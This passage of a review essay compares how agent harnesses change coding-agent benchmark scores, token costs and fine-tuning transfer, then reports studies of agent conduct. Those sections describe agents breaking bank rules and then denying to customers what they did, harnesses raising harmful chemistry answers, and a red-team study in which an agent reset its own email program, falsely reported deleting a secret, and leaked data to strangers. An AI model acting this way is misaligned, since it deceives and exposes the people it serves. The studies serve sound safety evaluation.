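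There were exceptions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the other 447 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other harnesses on the larger set.

### Why 45 tasks settle so little

A 13% flip rate on 45 tasks is about six tasks. Suppose one harness solves 22 tasks and another solves 20, and they disagree on six, which split four to two. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven happens 69% of the time. If all $d$ disagreements favour one harness, the probability is

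$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

which is 6% for five tasks and 3% for six. A difference of fewer than six tasks, or 13 points, therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that this comparison would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

For larger sets, a rough formula gives the smallest difference that one pair of runs would detect four times in five:

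$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With a flip rate of 14%, a test of 447 tasks can detect a difference as small as about 5 points. According to Liu and Han, Z.ai advertises that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points. Detecting a gain that small would take about 1,900 tasks, or several runs on fewer tasks.

A difference between harnesses can be statistically significant in one run of a test but not in another. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

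### Sixty-six pairings with one counted run

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude and GPT in their own vendors' harnesses. That makes 66 configurations. The largest differences were on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which has hard command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each. This table shows how many tasks each model solved:

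| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | not tested |

Claude beat GPT by five tasks in OpenHands, a large open-source harness, but lost by 19 in PI, which offers only four tools. Claude's own score fell from 57.1% to 30.2%, a drop of 27.0 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is

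$$\sqrt{\frac{0.571 \times 0.429 + 0.302 \times 0.698}{63}} \approx 0.085$$

or 8.5 points, so the drop is about 3.2 standard errors. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 650 comparisons. The runs actually used the same tasks, and a task that is too hard in one harness is often too hard in another, so the true standard error is probably smaller.

However, this drop is the largest of 114 differences between pairs of harnesses running the same model on the same benchmark. If the harness never mattered and all 114 comparisons were independent, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one difference reached 3.2 standard errors. The real chance is lower, because many of the comparisons share a run. But the largest of many measured differences is usually bigger than the true difference, so a repeat would probably find a drop of less than 27 points.

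Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so their data can't show how much a rerun would change. Liu and Han's flip rate allows a rough estimate. If a rerun flips 13% of 63 tasks, the totals from two identical runs should typically differ by about three tasks ($\sqrt{0.13 \times 63} \approx 2.9$), or about four at twice that flip rate. Claude's 17-task drop is much larger, so independent luck on each task is unlikely to explain it. A temporary fault that affects many tasks at once still could. For example, errors at the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on this benchmark.

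The reversal is less certain than the drop. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is 0.9 standard errors, so the two models may perform equally well there. GPT led in the other three shared harnesses, by 8 to 19 tasks. There is therefore better evidence that the harness changes the gap between these models than that it changes which one is ahead.

The best evidence that pairing a model with a particular harness can matter consistently comes from Kimi K3, which scored higher in openJiuwen than in its next-best harness on all three benchmarks, by 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points. Across the three benchmarks, it scored higher in openJiuwen on 55 tasks and lower on 27, a split that chance would rarely produce. But Li and colleagues built the agent themselves from openJiuwen, which is a toolkit, and on two of the benchmarks their version also showed the model how much time it had left.

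Liu and Han also found effects in particular pairings, so the two studies disagree mainly about how large these effects usually are. Their different methods may explain the disagreement. Liu and Han gave every harness the same limit of 300 steps and installed a search program that OpenCode couldn't download offline. Li and colleagues mostly kept each harness's default limits and used longer tasks, which give a bad default more chances to hurt performance.

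These results don't clearly support the binding constraint thesis. Among the three strongest models in the four shared harnesses, the variance between models was about twice the variance between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, and the two variances were about equal on the other two benchmarks.

### Errors, timeouts and limits

Li and colleagues examined 192 error signals in ten pairs of runs. Each pair used the same model on the same task, once in OpenHands and once in PI. The model started 180 of the responses to these errors without prompting from the harness. It diagnosed the error or made a targeted fix in 133 cases, and resolved the problem in 116 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness gave the model an error it could act on.

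One of Kimi's tasks was to move text in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, Kimi ran a command that left an image editor waiting for input forever. PI sets no time limit on commands, so Kimi received nothing more and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the editor had already saved the image, and passed. Missing time limits blocked 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT avoided much of this problem by setting its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI.

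OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action too often. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending edit requests that lacked the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored any points. In one case, Kimi had planned a working design, but OpenHands stopped the run before it wrote any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

The limit on the length of a single response can also end a run. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after a response is cut off, which ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts on Liu and Han's larger task set. All but one of those attempts failed. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks and ran each twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase could still be chance ($p = 0.076$), but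 it is consistent with the limit causing some of the failures.

Better feedback doesn't help a model that checks its work against the wrong standard. In 35 of Kimi's 45 failures with openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench 4, the final report said Kimi had verified every requirement. openJiuwen prompts the model to check everything again before finishing, but this prompt didn't decide the result in any pair of runs Li and colleagues read closely.

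### Trimming the history

A long task can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a simple way to save space. Once the text fills half the window, the harness cuts the middle out of old tool results and leaves the four newest complete. If the model repeats a failing command, the harness tells it to change its approach. The harness also corrects a few predictable command errors. The comparison version keeps everything and stops when the window is full.

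These are the results for a four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 bug-fixing tasks:

| Context window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with trimming and other aids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The trimmed version solved many more tasks in the smallest context window, but did no better or worse in the largest. Lewis also tried the smallest window with three other open-weight models, without adjusting the rules for them, and all three solved more tasks. Each version ran only once per task, so the gain of 11 tasks in the middle window could be chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of trimming from the effects of the other aids. The results for small windows matter most to people who run models at home, because they may not have enough memory for a long one.

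In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they varied context management separately. They tested four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. Managing the context raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending when the window filled. Deleting old tool results worked about as well as having the model summarise them. Some versions of the harness let the model retrieve deleted results, but models rarely did so and their accuracy didn't improve.

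Shortening the history can also make an agent perform worse. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program. Compressing the context lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.9. Hu and colleagues think the compression removed requirements and debugging details that the models needed later. A harness should therefore probably keep the full history until the context window is nearly full.

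### Whether stronger models need less help

Boris Cherny and Noam Brown expect elaborate harnesses to lose their advantage as models improve. Fan and colleagues tested part of this prediction by removing components from their harness. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified with a 128,000-token window. The "command line only" version has no separate tools for reading, searching or editing files.

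| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Command line only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The three Nemotron models fit the prediction. The smallest lost about half its score without the planning tool, while the largest did slightly better without it and better still with only a command line. Mistral doesn't fit, because it was as capable as the largest Nemotron model in the full harness but lost 23 points with only a command line. About a third of those command-line runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which relies more on commands, it scored 6.7 points higher without the extra tools. The effect of a harness therefore depends on how a model tends to work and the type of task, as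 well as on the model's general ability.

Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On a sample of 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

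One possible reason is that companies have trained their models heavily on bug fixing and much less on writing whole programs. But Cherny and Brown accept that agents need good tools, so not all of OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench is evidence against their view. Adding only file tools to mini-SWE-agent raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, about half of OpenCode's lead. The largest gain from a single component came from specialised helper agents, which Hu and colleagues designed for this kind of task. The models also ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to normal use.

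Latent.Space's newsletter cites two other results against elaborate harnesses. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own basic scaffolds. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs benchmarks, found small differences between a vendor's harness and a generic one, and which did better depended on the model. Both results agree with Liu and Han's reruns. Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and tried a year-old release. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of its usual result. These results suggest that a strong model doing familiar work can perform well with many different harnesses, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar work or weak models.

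### Small models on a home computer

People who run models at home often use much smaller ones than these. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses with four models that fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models had between 0.75 and 4.7 billion weights. Each agent had to produce files for 18 tasks, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1.

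Mingbird, a harness that Wang and Huang built for small models, had the highest average score at every model size. They planned a statistical comparison with a rival harness called goose for each of the four models, and two of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the 4.7-billion-weight model, Mingbird led its strongest rival by only 0.075. Wang and Huang also introduced the tasks, so the result needs independent testing.

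Mingbird's design centers on six checks that run before it accepts that the model has finished, but switching off all six made no clear difference to the score at any model size. A rule that blocks repeated actions mattered much more. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411, and the model produced no files for eight of the 18 tasks. Mingbird's rule probably helped because it blocks the repeated action but lets the run continue, whereas a rule against repetition in OpenHands often stopped Kimi before it could recover.

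Wang and Huang also found that a run can fail without appearing to. Across all the harnesses, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally with no error. Someone using a small local model should check that the files exist, even if the agent reports success.

### Tokens and money

The harness often affects cost more than success. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, while the difference in the number of tasks solved was small enough to be due to chance.

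If the harness's fixed text has $P$ tokens and each of $n$ steps adds $g$ more, a model that rereads everything at each step takes in a total of roughly

$$nP + \tfrac{1}{2}gn^2$$

Claude Code's fixed text has about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps and added about 1,308 tokens at each, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added about 1,037. The formula gives totals of 8.8 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent. The lightest harness used more tokens because it took more steps, and the tokens used by a growing history rise with the square of the number of steps. Vendors charge less for text the model has just read, and in this case the two harnesses cost almost the same.

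In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but token use varied much more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as goose (1,147,740 versus 28,142).

The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks and averaged 18 turns per task, so its total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's figure seems too low for an agent that has to reread its instructions and a growing history every turn. Vats and Golev took goose's total from a different kind of record than OpenCode's, and they name differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands came from the same kind of record,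 and OpenCode used only 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other.

Spending more also doesn't reliably improve results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. Each solved task cost about $8 in PI and $38 in DeepSeek Harness. Claude in PI cost about $67 per solved task, so PI isn't cheap for every model. In the tests for *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Code gave the same answers with a million-token context window as with its default window, but cost 53% more.

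### Training in one harness

A model can also learn habits from the harness it trains in. When Fan and colleagues gave Nemotron-3 30B only a command line for Terminal-Bench tasks, 66% of its runs ended after it tried to use tools it had learned in training but the harness didn't offer.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied open-weight models that other developers had fine-tuned for coding. Most public training examples for this purpose come from agents running in OpenHands. The table compares two of the fine-tuned models with the models they started from, using success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

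| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, before | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned as SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scored 29.3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The model it was fine-tuned from also scored 11.2 points lower there. The other 18.1 points come from fine-tuning, which raised the score by 24.5 points in OpenHands but by only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score dropped even more in OpenCode, by 44.2 points, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool requests.

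Thangarajah and colleagues say that models' scores vary much less between harnesses before fine-tuning than after. This is true in percentage points, but even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored almost three quarters lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from other people's published tests, so some of the differences may reflect how those tests were run.

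The researchers think the models mainly learn a harness's way of planning. To test this, they fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code that included explicit plans. The model's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, even though the test didn't ask for a plan. The researchers conclude that the planning skill transfers to other harnesses, but the evidence is weak because a single run on 500 tasks can't reliably detect a gain of less than about 5 points. The much larger gain in Claude Code is further evidence that training on runs from one harness helps most in that harness.

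The largest commercial models seem to depend less on their vendors' harnesses. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses. These vendors may train their models in many harnesses, which would reduce the advantage of using their own.

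### When a worse harness becomes the better one

Testing a model in a new harness without further training may underrate that harness if the model has learned to rely on the conventions of another. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a model with two billion weights to do simple web tasks in one harness, then reversed the order of the fields in its input, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. The model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the content and the correct actions stayed the same.

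They explain such changes by splitting an agent's result $J$ into two parts:

$$J = C - M$$

The result combines success with a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. The ceiling $C$ is the best result any model could achieve in the harness, and the mismatch $M$ is how far this model falls short of it. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so the result fell from 0.423 to −0.046. Further training in a harness can reduce the mismatch but can't raise the ceiling.

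Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has a ceiling of 0.44 and a mismatch of 0.02 in its old harness, for a result of 0.42. In a new harness, the ceiling is 0.48 but the mismatch is 0.15, so the result falls to 0.33. If further training reduces the mismatch to 0.03, the result rises to 0.45, higher than in the old harness.

Mu and colleagues gave a trained model a new action that makes two clicks at once. The model did worse at first, but after further training it did better than a copy that had trained for the same time in the old harness. They then looked at nine harness changes that had made a trained model worse. After further training, the seven changes that raised the limit on how well an agent could do all led to better results than the original model and harness, and the two that lowered it brought no gain.

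This worked on simple tasks where the researchers could calculate the ceiling exactly. For coding agents, they had to estimate it by using a stronger model in place of a perfect one. The estimates ranked five harnesses in the same order as the agent's actual accuracy did, but the top two estimates were 0.297 and 0.296, so their correct order may have been luck.

Someone who has a model's weights can train the model in a promising harness before deciding whether to use that harness. Most API customers have to choose the harness that works best with the model as it is.

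## Whether a different harness changes how an agent conducts itself

An agent can complete a task and still behave badly along the way. If a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, the agent might refund the right amount without checking that the charge was a duplicate, and the task would still count as a success. An agent's conduct also includes whether it flatters people, shows bias, refuses harmful requests, follows rules, and waits for the evidence it needs. A harness might change any of these even if, as Liu and Han usually found, it hardly changes how many tasks the agent completes.

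### Four safety tests in three harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on social bias, common misconceptions, flattery, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its October revision covers 60,112 scored answers. Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses:

- a tool loop, in which the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question
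- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first copy may revise it once
- a splitter, in which the model divides the question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call combines the results

Across the four tests, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe by each test's definition. The figure was 75.1% in the tool loop and 75.0% with the critic, both within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent. With the splitter it was 68.6%, 7.3 points lower than for direct answers.

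Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. Gringras inspected 150 runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call received the full question again, but it had to pick an option using output from workers, most of which had not received the options.

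To check this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 of them safely without a harness, 157 with the splitter, and 186 with the splitter and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 66% of the loss for three other models, but none of it for Llama 4. Much of the drop therefore came from lost information and doesn't show that the models became more biased. A company that split its customers' questions this way could still lose information that matters.

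The critic's average effect was small, but it also made the models too cautious in the bias test. Some passages in that test contain the answer to the question, and for the rest the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages without an answer but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages with one. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only their instructions. Mild instructions changed the bias score by less than 4 points in every model, while forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. In this case the text inside the harness mattered more than its structure, as the prompt view would predict.

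The tool loop was barely an agent, because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs and none of the tools could change anything outside the conversation.

### An average that hides opposite changes

In the flattery test, users describe themselves and their views before asking for an opinion. The table shows how often each model chose an answer that didn't simply agree with the user. It leaves out Gemini because the provider had served a different version of that model.

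| Model | Direct | Tool loop | Critic | Splitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

The splitter changed the score by only 0.4 points on average, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so anyone deploying either model shouldn't rely on the average.

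The splitter may have reduced flattery by hiding the user's opinions from the workers, which would help a model as agreeable as Llama 4. But it may also have increased flattery, because some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did this for half of the questions and Llama 4's for a quarter. Opus avoided flattery 19% of the time when its sub-questions repeated them, compared with 46% otherwise. The repetition may not have caused this difference, since Opus may have repeated opinions mainly on questions where it would have agreed anyway. Llama 4 also avoided flattery so rarely to begin with that almost any disruption would have raised its score.

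Gringras calculates that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of test explains 15.1%. These figures don't compare harnesses with models. The choice of test was bound to explain a lot because the tests measure different things and vary in difficulty. The harness's share also misses some effects, because opposite changes in different models cancel out. But models did differ more than harnesses on average. Among the five models with results on all four tests, direct scores ranged from 67.0% to 85.2%.

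### Keeping a bank's rules

Agents that can act give a better test of whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, with a forty-section manual and tools for jobs such as refunding fees and transferring money. The tools always worked, so the bank's software never stopped an agent from breaking a rule. A case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and did nothing forbidden.

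Each model handled 156 cases in five harnesses. In the pipeline, ordinary software looked everything up and then the model made one decision. In the tool loop, the model did its own lookups with the whole manual in its prompt. The other three harnesses modified the tool loop. One made the model search for the relevant rules, one added eighty harmless entries of customer history, and one had a second copy of the model approve every action and message.

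| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen's score ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% across harnesses, a difference of 18 cases. It was the worst of the four models when it had to search for the rules and the best when it had a reviewer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied by only three cases. On average across the table, a model's best and worst harnesses differed by 6.4 points, and the best and worst models in a given harness differed by 6.0. Harness and model therefore mattered about equally here, and neither had a very large effect.

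Huyut tested whether the harness matters more for some models than for others, which these scores alone don't show, and got $p = 0.07$. If harnesses affected all four models alike, results at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The test was also based on few errors, because for seven of the eleven kinds of rule, the agents were right at least 93% of the time in every harness except the one that required searching.

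The reviewer reduced cases with a violation from 60 to 40 out of 624, without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It used about 1.8 times as many input tokens as the plain loop. It didn't help with a rule that lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the agent. The models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made those mistakes more common. Huyut recommends leaving date calculations to ordinary code in the harness.

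In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent also denied to the customer what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. The harness may be partly responsible for what reads like a lie. The rate was highest, at 41%, in the pipeline, where the model had to list its actions before writing its message. In several of those cases, it corrected its date calculation partway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. The customer's second message was also scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

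### Acting too early or not at all

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents check the facts before they act. Their program follows each agent's steps and accepts an action only if the agent has already found the evidence for it. For example, looking up one charge doesn't justify refunding another, even if the amounts match. They ran five models, each in its own developer's harness and in a shared basic one built with the Inspect toolkit.

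On 131 tasks that required a single action, GLM-5.2 failed about equally often in both harnesses, but in different ways:

| Outcome for GLM-5.2 | ZCode, its developer's harness | Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acted before finishing the required checks | 66% | 29% |
| Never acted | 1% | 37% |
| All failures | 68% | 69% |

Success rates on these tasks show no difference between the harnesses, but the choice could matter a lot to a bank, because a refund paid too early may be hard to recover, while a missed one can still be paid later. In an emergency, an agent that never acts might be more dangerous than one that acts too early.

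Other behaviour changed less with the harness. Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks and ran three of the models in their developers' harnesses. The agents still acted in about half of the runs. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. With the warning, two agents each acted in 21 tasks instead of 23, and the third acted in 20 either way. Removing the record made DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45 percentage points less likely to act, both in its own harness and in Inspect. This suggests that the model determines much of this response, although with only 42 comparable tasks, the effect could still differ between the two harnesses by up to about 12 points.

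### Harmful requests to scientific agents

A harness can also weaken refusals. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, October 2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both without a harness and in five harnesses built for scientific work. They sent each request three times and measured the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to that share when the requests were undisguised.

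| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1 of the 50 requests on its own and to 36 in DrugAgent. That increase is far beyond chance, whereas a change of 2 or 4 percentage points is only one or two requests. Under adversarial pressure, many of the increases were larger, and the newest model was affected too.

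Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the harness is responsible, whether the instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls. STELLA caused no increase for any model when the requests were direct, but it did under adversarial pressure. For direct requests, DrugAgent's effect shrinks from 70 points to zero across the four models. Better training may have made the newer models refuse such requests in more settings, as the training view would suggest. But an answer too poor to be harmful also counts as safe, so a low score doesn't always mean the model refused.

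### Memory, tools and several users

The agents in these experiments dealt with one person at a time and started each task from scratch. People who run their own agents often give them lasting memory, broad access to a computer and an inbox that anyone can write to. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts and a command line, and could edit their own memory files and instructions.

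One researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a more drastic step, Ash reset the email program on its own machine. This cut off its email access, and its owner had to reinstall the program. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's server. The next day, the owner asked for a public summary of the previous day's events, and Ash published a post revealing that the secret existed.

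The harness accounted for the missing tool, the memory of the conversation and the power to reset the program. A chatbot with the same weights could have given bad advice about the email, but it couldn't have disabled anything.

In a chat app, the person writing is normally the person the assistant should help. The OpenClaw agents had several users, but they often treated strangers as people they should help too. They carried out most requests from non-owners unless the request looked suspicious, and Ash sent one non-owner a list of 124 emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from an email, then supplied the full email with the number still in it.

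Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their study gives no failure rates. Agents on both models obeyed strangers, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one model. But they didn't test a second harness, so they can't say how much a better one would help. A harness could, for instance, check in code who sent a request before allowing access to the owner's files.

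### Whether questionnaires reveal an agent's conduct

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what is right or what it would do. In March 2026, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argued that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do in that situation. They point to four differences:

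1. A questionnaire states the important facts. An agent may have to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
2. A questionnaire usually offers a few possible answers. An agent builds its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
3. A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
4. A harness adds memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model arrives at a decision.

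Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. They accept that a good questionnaire may be valid for risks that arise within a chat, and that one could work for agents if somebody showed that agents' answers predict their behaviour.

The study by Lin and colleagues provides a partial test of whether the harness matters. For 100 tasks, they gave models all the evidence and asked them to judge whether a proposed action was permitted, then had the same models do the tasks themselves. GLM-5.2 judged 97% correctly and completed 28% in Inspect, compared with 99% and 33% in ZCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 95% correctly and completed 52% in Inspect.

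This comparison oversimplifies the gap. All 100 proposed actions were permitted, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The models did correctly reject all 24 wrong actions in a separate check. But the second half of the test also required much more work, since the agents had to find the evidence and construct the action.

Lin and colleagues therefore ran a fairer version with equal numbers of actions to allow, block and postpone. Both halves supplied the proposed action, but the agents still had to find the evidence in the interactive half. Six pairings of model and harness had complete results. In four of them, the models did 5 to 13 points better when they received the evidence than when they had to look for it. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect did 22 points better, while GLM-5.2 in Inspect did 10 points worse. Badly formatted answers affected both of these results. The much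 smaller gaps suggest that these models usually identify acceptable actions correctly, and that more of their errors arise when they have to put an action together and decide when to take it.

An agent that scores high on judgement also isn't necessarily the most careful. In the main study, GLM-5.2 in ZCode tied for the best score on the judgement questions (97.7%) but had the worst on the interactive tasks (28.6%). Across all ten pairings of model and harness, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few pairings.

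These tests measure whether an agent acts carefully, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are mainly concerned with whether it would do harm. The chemistry requests come closer to testing for harm. GPT-5.2's answers outside a harness were a very poor guide to its behaviour in DrugAgent, but GPT-6-Luna's were a good guide for direct requests. The argument also applies to Gringras's tests, which are still questionnaires when a model answers them inside a harness. Their finding that a tool loop barely changes a model's safety is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can move money or delete files.

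## What fine-tuning changes, and how far the change spreads

A prompt or harness affects a model only while it is in use. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects remain after the user deletes every instruction, and anyone who downloads the fine-tuned model gets them too. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the trainer never considered.

### Full training and adapters

Fine-tuning usually uses a set of prompts paired with the replies the trainer wants. Software goes through the examples in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to make those replies more likely. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the software stores several other numbers for each weight it trains. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs about 512 gigabytes.

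Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper. It leaves each original matrix of weights $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

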